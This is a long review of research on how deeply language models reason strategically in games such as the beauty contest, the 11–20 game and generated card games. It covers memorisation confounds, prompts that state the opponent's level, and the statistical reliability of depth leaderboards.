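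Contributions don't measure depth of reasoning. Contributing nothing is the dominant action in a single round, as defecting is in the prisoner's dilemma, so selfish players at every level above 0 would choose it. A model that still contributes in the last round may be cooperating for the sake of cooperation, in which case deeper reasoning wouldn't lead it to stop.

Teo measures depth in this game by how much a model's contribution rises with the contributions of others. When the others' average rose by one token, the 32-billion-parameter model gave between 0.47 and 0.70 tokens more, depending on the temperature, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model gave between 0.12 and 0.23 more. But a selfish player who understands the game perfectly would give nothing in every case and score 0, the same as a player who ignores the others. The measure therefore reflects how strongly a model reciprocates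 rather than how many steps it reasons.

The study includes only one beauty contest and one public goods game, so it also can't show that a model reasons at the same level in games of the same category. Other results are evidence against this, at least if the beauty contest is a single category. Kader and Lee's estimates for o1-preview varied widely across versions of it, and in Kim's study, changing the opponent alone changed most models' levels. Affonso also found that more capable models stop cooperating in the last round of a game with a known end, so the lack of an endgame response may be specific to smaller models. Teo accepts that this ability may appear in models larger than those he tested.

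### How recall can produce two different levels

The idea that models recall answers is still plausible for famous games. Adding 200 to every number in the standard beauty contest disguises it. Players then pick a number from 200 to 300, and the target is 200 plus two-thirds of the distance from 200 to the average. Level 0 becomes 250, level 1 is 233.3, level 2 is 222.2 and the equilibrium is 200.

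A model that has read about the standard game may answer 0 because it remembers the equilibrium, and an analyst would record unlimited reasoning. In the disguised version, the model has to work out its answer. If it manages only one step, it picks 233 and the analyst records level 1. The model can reason equally well in both versions, but recall hides its limit in the standard game.

Recall can also lower the estimate of a model's level. Many descriptions of the beauty contest mention that people often guess around 22 or 33, so a model may repeat one of these numbers even if it could reason all the way to the equilibrium. In Kim's study, seven models had a median of exactly 22 against humans, which could come from calculation or memory. If a model recalls typical human choices in several famous games, its level may look stable across them but change in an unfamiliar game.

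Gao and colleagues tested which games the models knew by asking them 100 times each for the rules of the beauty contest and of the 11–20 game. The models described the beauty contest correctly in 75 to 100 percent of attempts. Only Claude 3 Sonnet ever described the 11–20 game correctly, in about 3 percent of attempts. This could help explain why all six of Kader and Lee's models had a higher tau in the beauty contest than in the 11–20 game, and why most did badly when p was 4/3.

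This test doesn't show that the models used memorized material to choose their answers. A model can have memorized a game's rules and still calculate its answer, or have been trained on descriptions of a game without linking them to its title. The results also date from August 2024. Gao and colleagues note that their findings could change once a model is trained on the original game or their paper, so newer models may already have been trained on material about the 11–20 game.

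### Familiar games with altered payoffs or names

A stronger test of recall is to change a familiar game so that the remembered answer no longer works. *Reasoning or Reciting? (2023)* used this approach on other kinds of tasks and found that language models' abilities often didn't carry over to the altered versions.

In *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026) tested several Claude models, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large on repeated games of rock-paper-scissors and the prisoner's dilemma. The models played against copies of themselves and against simple programs.

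One altered version of rock-paper-scissors triples the points at stake when rock meets paper. This changes the equilibrium from playing each action a third of the time to playing scissors 60 percent of the time and rock and paper 20 percent each. A player who still uses all three equally is easy to exploit, because an opponent who always plays paper wins an average of two-thirds of a point per round.

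Playing all three actions equally often is the equilibrium in the standard game, but in the altered game it is what a level-0 player who picks at random would do. Georgousis and colleagues found that many models stayed close to an equal mix after the payoffs changed. How often these models used each action is better evidence that they hadn't adjusted than their near-zero scores, because an equal mix and the equilibrium mix both break even on average against an equilibrium player.

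Changing only the names had less effect. When the researchers swapped the labels so that scissors beat rock and rock beat paper, the stronger Claude models remained fairly stable, while Mistral Large and, to a lesser extent, DeepSeek-R1 became less consistent. Mistral Large also played the prisoner's dilemma less consistently when the actions had stag hunt names but kept their original payoffs. Mistral Large and DeepSeek-R1 seem to have relied partly on familiar names, since the incentives were the same.

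In another version, the researchers gave the prisoner's dilemma the payoffs of a stag hunt, so that cooperating became the best response to a cooperator. Many models began to cooperate more, but the Claude Sonnet 4 models and DeepSeek-R1 often didn't take full advantage of the new payoffs. They may have defected out of habit, as in the original game, or preferred the option that doesn't require trust. The results fit both explanations, and the experiment measured points and cooperation, not levels of strategic reasoning.

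### Games without names

Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, tested Qwen3.5-9B on randomly generated payoff tables instead of a familiar game. The tables were for zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The model had to state how often each player should choose each action. An answer counted as successful if the two players' combined gain from switching strategies would be less than a fifth of the payoff range. The model had four attempts at each game.

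| Method | 2 × 2 | 3 × 3 | 5 × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 34% | 18% | 2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B with three solved examples | 10% | 2% | 0% |
| Play every action equally often | 18% | 4% | 4% |
| Pick the action with the best worst case | 72% | 74% | 28% |

The model did much worse than the rule of picking the action with the best worst case, but it did well on named games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Nie and colleagues conclude from this contrast that it had recalled the solutions to the named games. They suggest that the solved examples made the model do worse because it tried to match them as templates instead of calculating.

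Recall probably explains only part of the difference, because the unnamed games weren't disguised versions of the named ones. A player in the prisoner's dilemma only has to name one action, while the random games required the model to give exact probabilities in a format that a program could read. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, gave a readable answer only 8 percent of the time, so low scores on this task can reflect trouble with the format as well as weak reasoning.

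A closer test is to shuffle the rows and columns of a single game or add the same amount to every payoff, which changes the game's appearance but not its strategy. Nie and colleagues did this after training the model on freshly generated 2 × 2 and 3 × 3 games. On average, these changes altered its score by at most about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on correct solutions also raised its success rate in 5 × 5 games to 61 percent, although it had never trained on games of that size. Training can therefore reduce dependence on familiar games.

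### Newly generated games and the latest models

The games in *GENSTRAT* are a better guide to current models because they are new and have no published solutions to memorise. Shadarevian and colleagues tested twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in 50 of these games. They calculated the equilibrium for 27 and had ten of the models play against it. The five most capable broke even, while the three weakest lost an average of 0.88 chips per deal. GPT-6 Astra made the best available choice in 99.1 percent of the decisions that the researchers could score.

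Memorised solutions can't explain these results, though general knowledge of poker and similar games may have helped. The findings about recall in 2024 models and small models therefore don't apply to the strongest models of 2026.

The models' results in the 50 games also predicted their ranking in ten new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.96. For six games of other kinds, including a board game, a market and a negotiation, the correlations ranged from 0.66 to 0.88. Rankings were much more stable here than in the studies that estimated levels or tau.

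The comparison included models of very different ability, from Llama 3.3 70B to GPT-6 Astra, which makes a stable ranking more likely. In the eight hardest games, the top six models' results were too close to rank. The ranking measures how many chips a model wins, and a model can play well without predicting how many steps its opponent will take. Shadarevian and colleagues examined the models' written reasoning and found that more thought about the opponent wasn't associated with higher winnings, even in games where the best choice depended more on who the opponent was.

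## Language models told how deeply to reason

A language model that asks for 19 in the 11–20 game may be unable to reason further, or it may expect its opponent to ask for 20. Researchers can remove this ambiguity by telling the model how deeply its opponent reasons, which leaves only one correct depth for its reply. This tests the model's capacity rather than the level it would pick on its own.

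In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Binchi Zhang and Atrisha Sarkar ran such a test in August 2026 with four models, four games and reasoning depths of up to 10 steps. Manning and Horton instead gave a model instructions about its own level of reasoning and checked whether the instructions still worked in new games.

### Games in which every level acts differently

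Zhang and Sarkar require their games to have level-k distinguishability up to some limit K. If a(k) is the action of a level-k player, then

a(j) ≠ a(k) whenever 0 ≤ j < k ≤ K

Their example of a game that fails this condition is a negotiation game that an earlier study had used to measure depth. Two players each claim a bundle from a pool of items. Both get what they claimed if the claims fit within the pool, and otherwise neither gets anything. Suppose the pool is three books and two hats, and a level-0 player claims two books and one hat. A level-1 player claims everything left, one book and one hat. A level-2 player expects that claim and takes the rest, two books and one hat. Levels 0 and 2 therefore act alike, whatever the level-0 player claims.

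No game with a limited number of options can distinguish every level, because the chain of best responses must eventually repeat an earlier action, as it does at level 10 in the original 11–20 game. Adding options doesn't always help. In Zhang and Sarkar's modified version, players ask for 50 to 70 points and get the main bonus if they ask for exactly two less than the opponent, so the chain includes only 11 of the 21 options.

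Even when the condition holds, a player can arrive at an action without going through the reasoning steps behind it. In three of the four games, the action changes by a constant amount from one level to the next, so a model that has worked out the first step can find the level-8 action by multiplication, without thinking through eight layers of belief.

### A ring game without a constant step

Zhang and Sarkar designed a game, Ring 11–20, that rules out this shortcut. Five players sit in a ring, and each picks a whole number from 1 to 20. Players earn as many points as the number they pick, plus a bonus of 10 if it is exactly 3 below their left neighbour's number and a bonus of 3 if it is exactly 7 above their right neighbour's. A level-k player expects both neighbours to play at level k−1.

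A level-0 player ignores the bonuses and picks 20. Levels 1, 2 and 3 each go down by 3, to 17, 14 and 11. A level-4 player expects both neighbours to pick 11 and compares three options:

- 8 earns 8 + 10 = 18
- 20 earns 20, without a bonus
- 18 earns 18 + 3 = 21

The best choice is 18, so the sequence jumps up instead of continuing down to 8. For levels 0 to 9, it runs

20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13

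and level 10 returns to 20. A player who kept subtracting 3 would be right only at levels 1 to 3.

The table shows the other three games.

| Game | Rules | Actions from level 0 to level 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 | ask for 50 to 70 and receive it; a bonus of 24 for asking for exactly 2 less than the opponent, or 8 for exactly 1 less | 70, 68, 66, …, 50 |
| All-pay auction | bid 0 to 10; both players pay their bids; the higher bidder wins 12, and a tie gives each player 6 | 0, 1, 2, …, 10 |
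| Nash demand game | demand 1 to 20; both get their demands if these add up to 20 or less; otherwise the lower demand earns 80 percent of its value and the higher one nothing | 20, 19, 18, …, 11, then 9 |

The last step in the Nash demand game is larger than the others because, against a demand of 11, giving way by demanding 9 earns 9, while undercutting by demanding 10 earns only 8.

### Opponents described in the prompt

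The four models were Qwen 3.6 27B, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They faced opponents at levels 0 to 9, so the correct replies were at levels 1 to 10. Each model answered 20 times for every combination of game and level. The table shows how often each model gave exactly the right action. It leaves out level 10 in the ring game, where the right action is the same as at level 0.

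| Model | Modified 11–20 | All-pay auction | Nash demand | Ring 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91.0% | 92.5% | 83.5% | 86.0% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 89.5% | 91.0% | 86.5% | 86.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.5% | 87.5% | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0% | 54.0% | 49.0% | 41.1% |

Each model's accuracy was fairly similar across the games, except that Gemma's dropped in the ring game. Gemma's accuracy also tended to fall at levels 9 and 10.

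The ring game provides the best evidence that the models worked through the steps, because subtracting 3 each time would give the right answer in only 33 percent of trials. A constant step would score 100 percent in the modified 11–20 game and the auction, and 90 percent in the Nash demand game, which is more than any of the models achieved.

These results are much better than those of Nie and colleagues, whose model solved few unnamed payoff tables, but the task was also easier. The prompt specified a starting point and how the opponent reasoned from there. The models then had to repeat a simple calculation the right number of times.

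### One step short

Sonnet was usually right up to level 4, and beyond that it tended to play one level too low. A model that always followed this pattern would score 44 percent in the ring game and 40 percent in the others, close to Sonnet's actual results. If answers within one level of the target count as correct, Sonnet's accuracy rises to between 91 and 100 percent.

Zhang and Sarkar checked whether the models had miscalculated a best response at any step. They had another model, Claude Opus 4.8, copy out the chain of actions from each model's written reasoning without seeing the description of the opponent or the final answer. They then measured the chain's length and the share of its steps that were correct best responses.

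If the opponent in the modified 11–20 game is at level 5, the correct chain is 70, 68, 66, 64, 62, 60, and the correct reply is 58. A model that ends the chain at 62 and replies with 60 has calculated every best response correctly but has stopped one step too early. Most of Sonnet's errors were of this kind. Like the other models, Sonnet usually gave a reply that fit its stated prediction of the opponent's move.

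Sonnet stayed one level below the target as the target rose, so a limit on how far it can reason is unlikely to explain the gap. A model that could manage only four steps would have stayed at level 4.

The wording of the prompt may explain why Sonnet started to fall short at level 4. For opponents at levels 0 to 3, the prompt described the opponent in ordinary language, for example as someone who assumes that the player is a basic strategist. From level 4 on, it gave a number, as in "Your opponent is Level 5", and explained what the number meant. Sonnet may have played at that level instead of one level above it. Zhang and Sarkar acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of depth.

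The experiment stopped at level 10 and didn't include the strongest models of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, so it didn't establish an upper limit for language models in general.

### Opponents known only from past play

In a second condition, the prompt left out the description, but the model could look up 30 of the opponent's past choices. Zhang and Sarkar generated these choices with a formula that included random mistakes, using three amounts of noise. Under this formula, a level-1 opponent in the modified 11–20 game asks for 68 about 96 percent of the time with the least noise and about 10 percent of the time with the most.

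Accuracy at the clearest setting was 81 to 91 percent in the modified 11–20 game, 55 to 66 percent in the ring game, 10 to 18 percent in the auction and below 3 percent in the Nash demand game. It was lower at the two noisier settings. Zhang and Sarkar conclude that inferring an opponent's level is much harder for models than following a description, and that the difficulty depends on the game.

However, this condition doesn't require many steps of reasoning. If most of an opponent's past requests are 60, the best reply is 58. A model can find that in one step without knowing that 60 is the level-5 request. This may be why Sonnet was more accurate in this condition than with a description in two of the games, scoring 81 percent rather than 49 in the modified 11–20 game and 61 percent rather than 41 in the ring game.

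The scoring probably explains much of the difference between games. An answer counted as correct only if it was the best response to an opponent who never makes mistakes, but the best response to a noisy opponent can be different. In the auction, a level-1 opponent at the clearest setting bids 1 about 67 percent of the time and 2 about 22 percent of the time. A bid of 2, which was scored as correct, earns 7.4 on average against this opponent, while a bid of 3 earns 8.1. In the Nash demand game, the answer scored as correct against a level-1 opponent is 18, which earns 5.9 on average, while a demand of 15 earns 10.5.

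The last column of the table shows what a player who always maximised their average payoff against these opponents would have scored. It is calculated from the paper's payoffs and its formula for past choices.

| Game | Models, opponent described | Models, opponent inferred | Payoff maximiser, opponent inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 | 49–91% | 81–91% | 80% |
| Ring 11–20 | 41–87% | 55–66% | 44% |
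| All-pay auction | 54–93% | 10–18% | 10% |
| Nash demand | 49–88% | under 3% | 0% |

The games rank in the same order of difficulty for the payoff maximiser as for the models. The low scores therefore don't show that the models misjudged their opponents, since the models may have judged them correctly and allowed for mistakes. In the auction, the payoff maximiser usually bids one more than the correct answer. Most of the models' answers were also within one level of the correct answer, but the published scores don't show whether they were too high or too low.

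The same problem affects the apparent failure at level 10. Against a level-9 opponent in the modified 11–20 game, the answer counted as correct was 50, but the models asked for 70 in 64 of 80 trials. The opponent asks for 52 only about 76 percent of the time, so asking for 50 earns about 68 on average. Asking for 70 always earns 70, so it was the better choice.

Against level-0 opponents, the models seemed to reason several steps too far, but level 0 in this condition meant choosing at random instead of choosing the anchor. The best bid against random bids in the auction is 10, which the scoring treats as level 10.

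Zhang and Sarkar also report that models did better when they wrote in their reasoning that the opponent was thinking about the model's own choice. Sonnet was right in 40 percent of the trials where it wrote this and in 19 percent of the others. But this may be because models write it more often in games where the answer is easier to find. Comparing models also doesn't support the claim that this kind of reasoning improves accuracy. Sonnet used it in only 6 percent of trials and had the highest overall accuracy in this condition, at about 21 percent, while DeepSeek used it in 66 percent of trials and was right about 18 percent of the time.

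### Reasoning instructions tuned on one game

Manning and Horton wanted GPT-4o to predict how people play, so they looked for instructions that made its choices resemble human ones. Without such instructions, GPT-4o asked for 19 in 87 percent of 1,000 runs of the 11–20 game, while the Tel Aviv students' requests were spread over several levels.

The researchers wrote ten instructions, most of which assigned a level or a range of levels, such as "You vary between a 1, 2, and 3-level thinker." They looked for the mixture of instructions that best matched the students' requests. In that mixture, 47 percent of the simulated players varied between levels 1 and 3, 34 percent varied between levels 0 and 5, and 11 percent picked low numbers at random. Most of the rest requested 20, the safe choice.

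Manning and Horton then applied the same mixture, without further tuning, to Arad and Rubinstein's two variants of the game. They measured the mixture's error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the predicted share of each choice equals the actual share.

| Version of the 11–20 game | Error without instructions | Error with the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Original, used for tuning | 2.7 | 0.3 |
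| Costless | 0.93 | 0.15 |
| Cycle | 0.95 | 0.28 |

They also tried instructions to always pick a particular number. A mixture of these matched the original data perfectly but did worse in both variants than GPT-4o without instructions, because the simulated players couldn't respond to the new payoffs. Even in the original game, the best mixture of historical personas, which was 89 percent Julius Caesar, hardly improved the fit.

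The level instructions also worked in four new games with numbers from 1 to 10 or 1 to 7. The mixture's error in predicting how 955 people played these games was 53 to 73 percent lower than the error without instructions.

For a broader test, Manning and Horton generated 883,320 games by varying the range of numbers, the guaranteed payoff, and the size and rule of the bonus. Some games reward undercutting, while others reward choosing the same number as the other player or a different one. The final analysis covered 4,249 people playing 1,490 of these games. On average, the mixture assigned people's actual choices 1.54 times the probability that GPT-4o did without instructions, 1.48 times that of a cognitive hierarchy model with a tau of 1.5, and 1.38 times that of the equilibrium.

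The mixture's probabilities were only 1.22 times those of a prediction that all numbers are equally likely. That prediction therefore did better than the cognitive hierarchy model, the equilibrium and GPT-4o without instructions. Some of the mixture's advantage may come from spreading its predictions over more numbers rather than from reasoning in levels.

This test also can't show whether the simulated players kept their assigned levels. Manning and Horton note that the games vary too much to tell reliably which level a choice belongs to, so they only compared the predicted choices with the actual ones.

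### Whether an imposed level travels better

The best evidence that a level set by the prompt carries over to new games comes from prompts that described the opponent. With these prompts, Qwen's and DeepSeek's accuracy varied by less than ten percentage points across four games with very different payoffs. By contrast, Kader and Lee's estimate of tau for o1-preview, which was not told what level to use, fell sharply between the beauty contest and the 11–20 game.

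These results come from different models and different measures, so they don't settle the question. A direct test would estimate one model's level in the same games with and without a stated level. Zhang and Sarkar always fixed the opponent's level, either in the prompt or through its past choices, so they didn't observe how the models would play when free to form their own expectations.

If models recall a level for each category of game, as Teo suggests, then stating a level might help. The instruction could override this habit if the model interprets it the same way in every game. Sonnet seems to have done so, since it fell one step short of the stated level in all four games.

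A model's level can also be very stable without instructions, at least among similar games. Uninstructed, GPT-4o mostly asked for 19 in all three versions of the 11–20 game, which an analyst would record as a steady level 1. This stability can be a drawback for simulating people. GPT-4o predicted people's choices worse than the simulated players told how deeply to reason, whose choices shifted between versions as people's did.

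Some people also keep a level without instructions when the games are similar. Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006), in *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, had 88 untrained people play 16 guessing games, each with at least 200 possible guesses. Of these people, 43 made exactly the guess that a single type predicts in at least 7 games. Among those 43, 20 matched level 1, 12 level 2, 3 level 3 and 8 the equilibrium. Showing a clear advantage for an imposed level would therefore require testing it across different kinds of games.

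### Comparison with people facing computers

Chen and colleagues also fixed beliefs by using fully rational computer opponents, which made people's levels somewhat easier to predict from one family of games to the other. In *Cognitive ability and the effect of strategic uncertainty*, Hanaki, Jacquemet and colleagues (2015) also paired people with a computer program whose behaviour the participants knew, and found that uncertainty about a human partner affected people with higher cognitive ability more than others. Fixing beliefs can therefore change the differences between players as well as reveal them.

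The comparison with language models is limited because the two sets of players had to work out different amounts for themselves. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a low level could mean that someone never discovered the chain of reasoning. Zhang and Sarkar's prompts supplied most of that chain, particularly from level 4 on, where they defined a level-k player and described level 0, so a low score is more likely to mean that a model miscounted or misread the instructions.

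Stating the opponent's level also works in the modified 11–20 game, the auction and the ring game. In these games, a player can work out the opponent's choice from its level (level 5, for example) and the level-0 starting point, but not from knowing only that the opponent is rational.

Finally, Chen and colleagues compared hundreds of people, while Zhang and Sarkar had only four models. When the prompt described the opponent, Sonnet ranked last in all four games, but the other three models each ranked first at least once and were within five percentage points of one another in every game except the ring game. That is too little variation to show whether a model with more capacity in one game also has more in another.

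## What one depth number can summarise

A leaderboard that gives each language model one depth score relies on three premises:

- All the games measure the same quantity, so averaging them makes sense.
- The lasting differences between models are larger than the changes in a model's standing from game to game.
- The score predicts how deeply a model will reason in a game that nobody has tested yet.

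Researchers can check all three with the same data, as long as several models play several games many times each.

### Splitting up the variation

The level that one model shows in one run of one game is a sum of several parts:

level = overall average + model effect + game effect + model-by-game effect + sampling error

Generalizability theory, a method from psychological testing, estimates how much each of four parts contributes to the variation in scores. The model effect is how far a model's average over all games lies above or below the overall average. The game effect raises or lowers every model's score by the same amount. The model-by-game effect is what a model gains or loses in a particular game beyond those two effects. Sampling error is the variation between repeated answers to the same prompt.

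Suppose that 20 models play 13 games 100 times each, and that every answer reveals a level. The calculation starts with the repeated runs:

1. Sampling: the 100 answers from one model in one game have a variance of 1, so their average has a sampling variance of 1/100 = 0.01.
2. Model-by-game: after removing each model's overall average and each game's overall average, the average levels still have a variance of 0.40. Sampling accounts for 0.01 of this, which leaves 0.39.
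3. Model: the models' averages over 13 games have a variance of 0.131. The variation from step 2 contributes 0.40/13 = 0.031, which leaves 0.10.
4. Game: the games' averages over 20 models have a variance of 0.52. The variation from step 2 contributes 0.40/20 = 0.02, which leaves 0.50.

Tau describes a set of answers, so a researcher would have to estimate it separately in several batches, such as five batches of 20, and treat each batch as one run. With only one run per game, the researcher could not separate the model-by-game effect from sampling error. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) has the same limit because its data contain one observation per combination of conditions.

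In this example, levels in any two games correlate at 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.39 + 0.01) = 0.2. Running each game 10,000 times instead of 100 would raise the correlation only to 0.204, because more runs don't reduce the model-by-game variation. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit in leaderboards for AI agents, where a model's results also depend on its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and carries out its actions. Infinitely many tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.10, because each benchmark covered so few scaffolds.

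The game effect is the largest source of variance in the example. It doesn't affect the ranking if every model plays the same games, but it does affect a claim such as "this model reasons at level 2". Generalizability theory therefore has two reliability coefficients. The relative coefficient, for rank-order persistence, ignores the game effect and is 0.2 for a single game here. The absolute coefficient, for absolute persistence, counts the game effect as error and is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.40 + 0.50) = 0.1.

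The same steps give a rough breakdown for the four models in Kader and Lee's data that have a tau in all three games. The game accounts for about 75 percent of the variation, the model for 14 percent, and the model-by-game effect and sampling error together for 12 percent. The second premise therefore seems to hold, but only because of o1-preview. Without that model, the variance between models drops from 0.37 to 0.01.

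Such a split is very uncertain with so few models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applies the method to the safety scores of five models on four benchmarks with four scaffolds. The model-by-benchmark effect accounts for about 59 percent of the variation. The reliability of the models' scores is 0.25, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0 to 0.88, so the ranking of the models could be useless or good.

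The split also treats all models as if their levels vary equally between games. *Beyond statistical significance* (2025), which concerns tests in several languages, instead separates each model's variation between languages from its variation between repeated runs. Doing the same for games would show which models have a steady level. In Kader and Lee's three games, the standard deviation of tau is 1.6 for o1-preview and 0.7 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking.

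### A repeatable average that predicts poorly

A correlation of 0.2 between games is realistic, since the three rank correlations between different kinds of games in Jia and colleagues' data average about that. If levels in any two games correlate at r, the Spearman–Brown formula, n × r / [1 + (n − 1) × r], gives the reliability of an average over n games. With r = 0.2 and 13 games, the reliability is 13 × 0.2 / (1 + 12 × 0.2) = 0.76. If researchers repeated the study with 13 other games of the same sort, the two sets of averages would correlate at 0.76. Most people would call a leaderboard based on these averages fairly reliable.

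Its correlation with the level in one new game is much lower:

correlation with a new game = r × √n / √[1 + (n − 1) × r]

This gives a correlation of 0.2 × 3.61 / 1.84 = 0.39, so a model's average explains only about 15 percent of the variation in levels in the new game. The formula equals √(r × reliability), so even a perfectly reliable average can't correlate with a single new game at more than √r.

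| Games in the average | Reliability | Correlation with one new game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 13 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| 50 | 0.93 | 0.43 |
| no limit | 1.00 | 0.45 |

Suppose Model A has a higher average level than Model B over the 13 games. If levels are normally distributed, A has a 78 percent chance of also having the higher average over 13 other games, but only a 63 percent chance of having the higher level in a single new game. The second chance is lower because averaging over many games reduces the influence of model-by-game effects, which remain in full in a single game.

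Predictions are worse still when the tested games resemble each other more than they resemble the new one. Suppose models' levels in 13 versions of the beauty contest correlate with each other at 0.6 and with their levels in an auction at 0.1. The average level across the 13 versions has a reliability of 0.95 but correlates with the level in the auction at only 0.13. High reliability therefore doesn't show that the games measure a general depth of reasoning.

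The same number of runs would be better spread over different families of games. Hardy and colleagues calculated that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine agent benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of the model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75.

Reliability also depends on what is being ranked. Hardy and colleagues found reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.99 for rankings of complete systems, each a model with a fixed scaffold, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for rankings of the underlying models. Similarly, a depth score obtained with one prompt may be a good measure of a model with that prompt but a poor measure of the model in general.

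### Evidence for a common factor

If models used one ability in all strategic games, those that did well in one would tend to do well in the others. The best evidence that they do comes from *GENSTRAT*, the betting-game benchmark from Shadarevian and colleagues. Their generator assembles card games at random from parts such as betting rounds, auctions and chances to look at an opponent's card. They kept 2,000 of the 12,351 games it produced, mainly by rejecting ones that ran too long or favoured one seat, and chose 50 that differed as much as possible. Models played each deal twice, swapping seats, so a good hand couldn't favour either. They measured a model's strength by the chips it gained per game, adjusted for its opponents.

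After correcting for noise, the variance was 0.76 between models and 0.26 for the model-by-game effect. The second premise holds by a wide margin here, although much of that margin comes from the weakest model, Llama 3.3 70B. Without Llama, the variances fall to 0.19 and 0.13, and the confidence interval for their ratio no longer rules out a model-by-game effect as large as the differences between models.

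Part of the model-by-game effect also comes from gaps between models that change size while the ranking stays the same. If one model leads another by one chip in one game and by three in the next, the split counts the change as a model-by-game effect. Shadarevian and colleagues looked for such patterns by removing each model's average strength and then running a factor analysis, which searches for a few common patterns behind many scores. One factor explained 38 percent of the remaining variation. Strong models gain and weak ones lose in games that score high on this factor, which are mostly games where the best action depends heavily on unseen cards and later moves. The gap between the best and worst model was 1.8 chips in the one-third of games where these mattered least and 5.0 chips in the one-third where they mattered most.

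Based on the variances for all twelve models, a model's average over the 50 games should correlate at about 0.86 with its true strength in one new game of the same type, or 0.76 without Llama. In the researchers' own tests on six games of other kinds, the rank correlation was at most 0.88 for any single game and 0.95 for all six combined. In ten card games without betting, the rank correlation was 0.83.

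Some models still did much better in one kind of game than in another. Claude Fable 5.1 came first of ten models in the board game and third in the market game, but between sixth and eighth in three card games. Ranking the models by how often they won instead of by how many chips they gained also changed the order noticeably (rank correlation 0.77). In the negotiation, the leaderboard predicted how much a model earned for itself (0.82) better than how much value the two players created together (0.54).

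There is good evidence for a common factor in how well models play, at least in these two-player games, though the chips a model wins don't directly measure how deeply it reasons.

Studies of people have found a weaker common factor. Liu (2014), in *Uncover Components of Individual's Strategic IQ*, analysed how much 72 students could expect to earn in 33 games. The largest component explained 21 percent of the variation and mainly reflected the ability to reason backwards from the end of a game. If every pair of games were equally correlated, that correlation would be about 0.19, close to the 0.2 in the example above.

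The correlations depended on the kind of game. In one kind, students chose squares on a grid and tried to land a set distance from their opponent's square. Their earnings when both players chose at once correlated at 0.40 with their earnings in a simpler version, where they moved first against a computer and the targets differed along only one dimension. The correlation with their earnings in simple two-stage games about whether to trust another player's choice was only 0.04. In the games against the computer, students who did well with one-dimensional targets weren't reliably better with two-dimensional ones (a correlation of 0.16). The share of optimal choices fell from 79 percent with one-dimensional targets to 41 percent with two-dimensional ones, so the extra dimension seems to have required more than the same backward reasoning.

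In *Assessing Actual Strategic Behavior to Construct a Measure of Strategic Ability*, Bilancini, Boncinelli and Mattiassi (2019) tested 187 students with eight simple games and two complex ones. For the twelve scores from the simple games, Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of whether test items belong together, was only 0.36, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.04. The researchers had expected a low value because they designed the games to test four abilities: finding the best action, reasoning in several steps, judging what others want and judging how capable others are. The four resulting factors were almost unrelated, with no correlation above 0.22.

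These results support a narrow measure of depth more than a general measure of strategic ability. Scores for multi-step reasoning in a shooting game had a correlation of 0.35 with scores in the beauty contest and 0.20 with scores in an ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split money and the other can reject the split. Success in the beauty contest also depends on guessing how far the others will reason, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean a high level of reasoning.

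Researchers can also estimate from the data how many abilities to distinguish. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) does this using video games such as Sokoban and 2048 and standard language-model benchmarks. It describes each model by several abilities and each test by a weighted mix of them. This can show which games' scores are likely to predict each other, but the abilities don't always have a clear meaning, and different sets of abilities can fit the same scores equally well.

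### Other ways to report depth

The table lists five alternatives to a single number. The amounts of data are illustrative and assume 100 answers per prompt unless the table gives another basis.

| What to report | Data needed | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| A level for each game family, with an interval | 400 answers per family, from four games | predicting choices in similar games |
| The full distribution of levels | about 1,000 answers per game, to know each share within 3 percentage points | simulating people, finding the best reply to a model |
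| Only the order of the models | 1,300 answers from each of 20 or more models, in 13 games | choosing between models |
| Capacity and realised level separately | 200 answers per game with the opponent's level stated, 100 without | judging what a model could do against a stronger opponent |
| A rule that gives the level for each opponent and game | 3,600 answers, from four games, three opponents and three stakes | predicting an agent whose circumstances change |

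Reporting one level for each family of games is the smallest change from current practice, but the interval has to cover variation between games as well as between answers. Suppose a model's average levels in four auctions are 1.6, 2.0, 2.4 and 2.8, each with a standard error of 0.1. If the 95 percent interval for the overall average reflects only variation between answers, it is 2.2 ± 0.1 and describes only those four auctions. The interval for the average across all auctions of this type is 2.2 ± 0.8. The level in one new auction could lie anywhere within 2.2 ± 1.8, which barely excludes level 0.

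The full distribution matters most when someone has to respond to other players' choices. If every opponent in the 11–20 game is at level 2, they all ask for 18, and asking for 17 earns 37. If half are at level 1 and half at level 3, the average level is still 2, but asking for 17 earns 17. The best request is then 18, which earns 28 on average.

Simulating people also requires the distribution of levels, because people's choices vary more than a single language model's. A model's average choice can also differ from people's. Teo cites an experiment by Alekseenko and colleagues in which frontier models guessed around 18 in beauty contests, compared with 37 for people. Manning and Horton found that a distribution of levels carries over to new games better than a copy of people's exact choices. For example, an instruction to offer $6 to $9 makes sense when dividing $20 but not $5.

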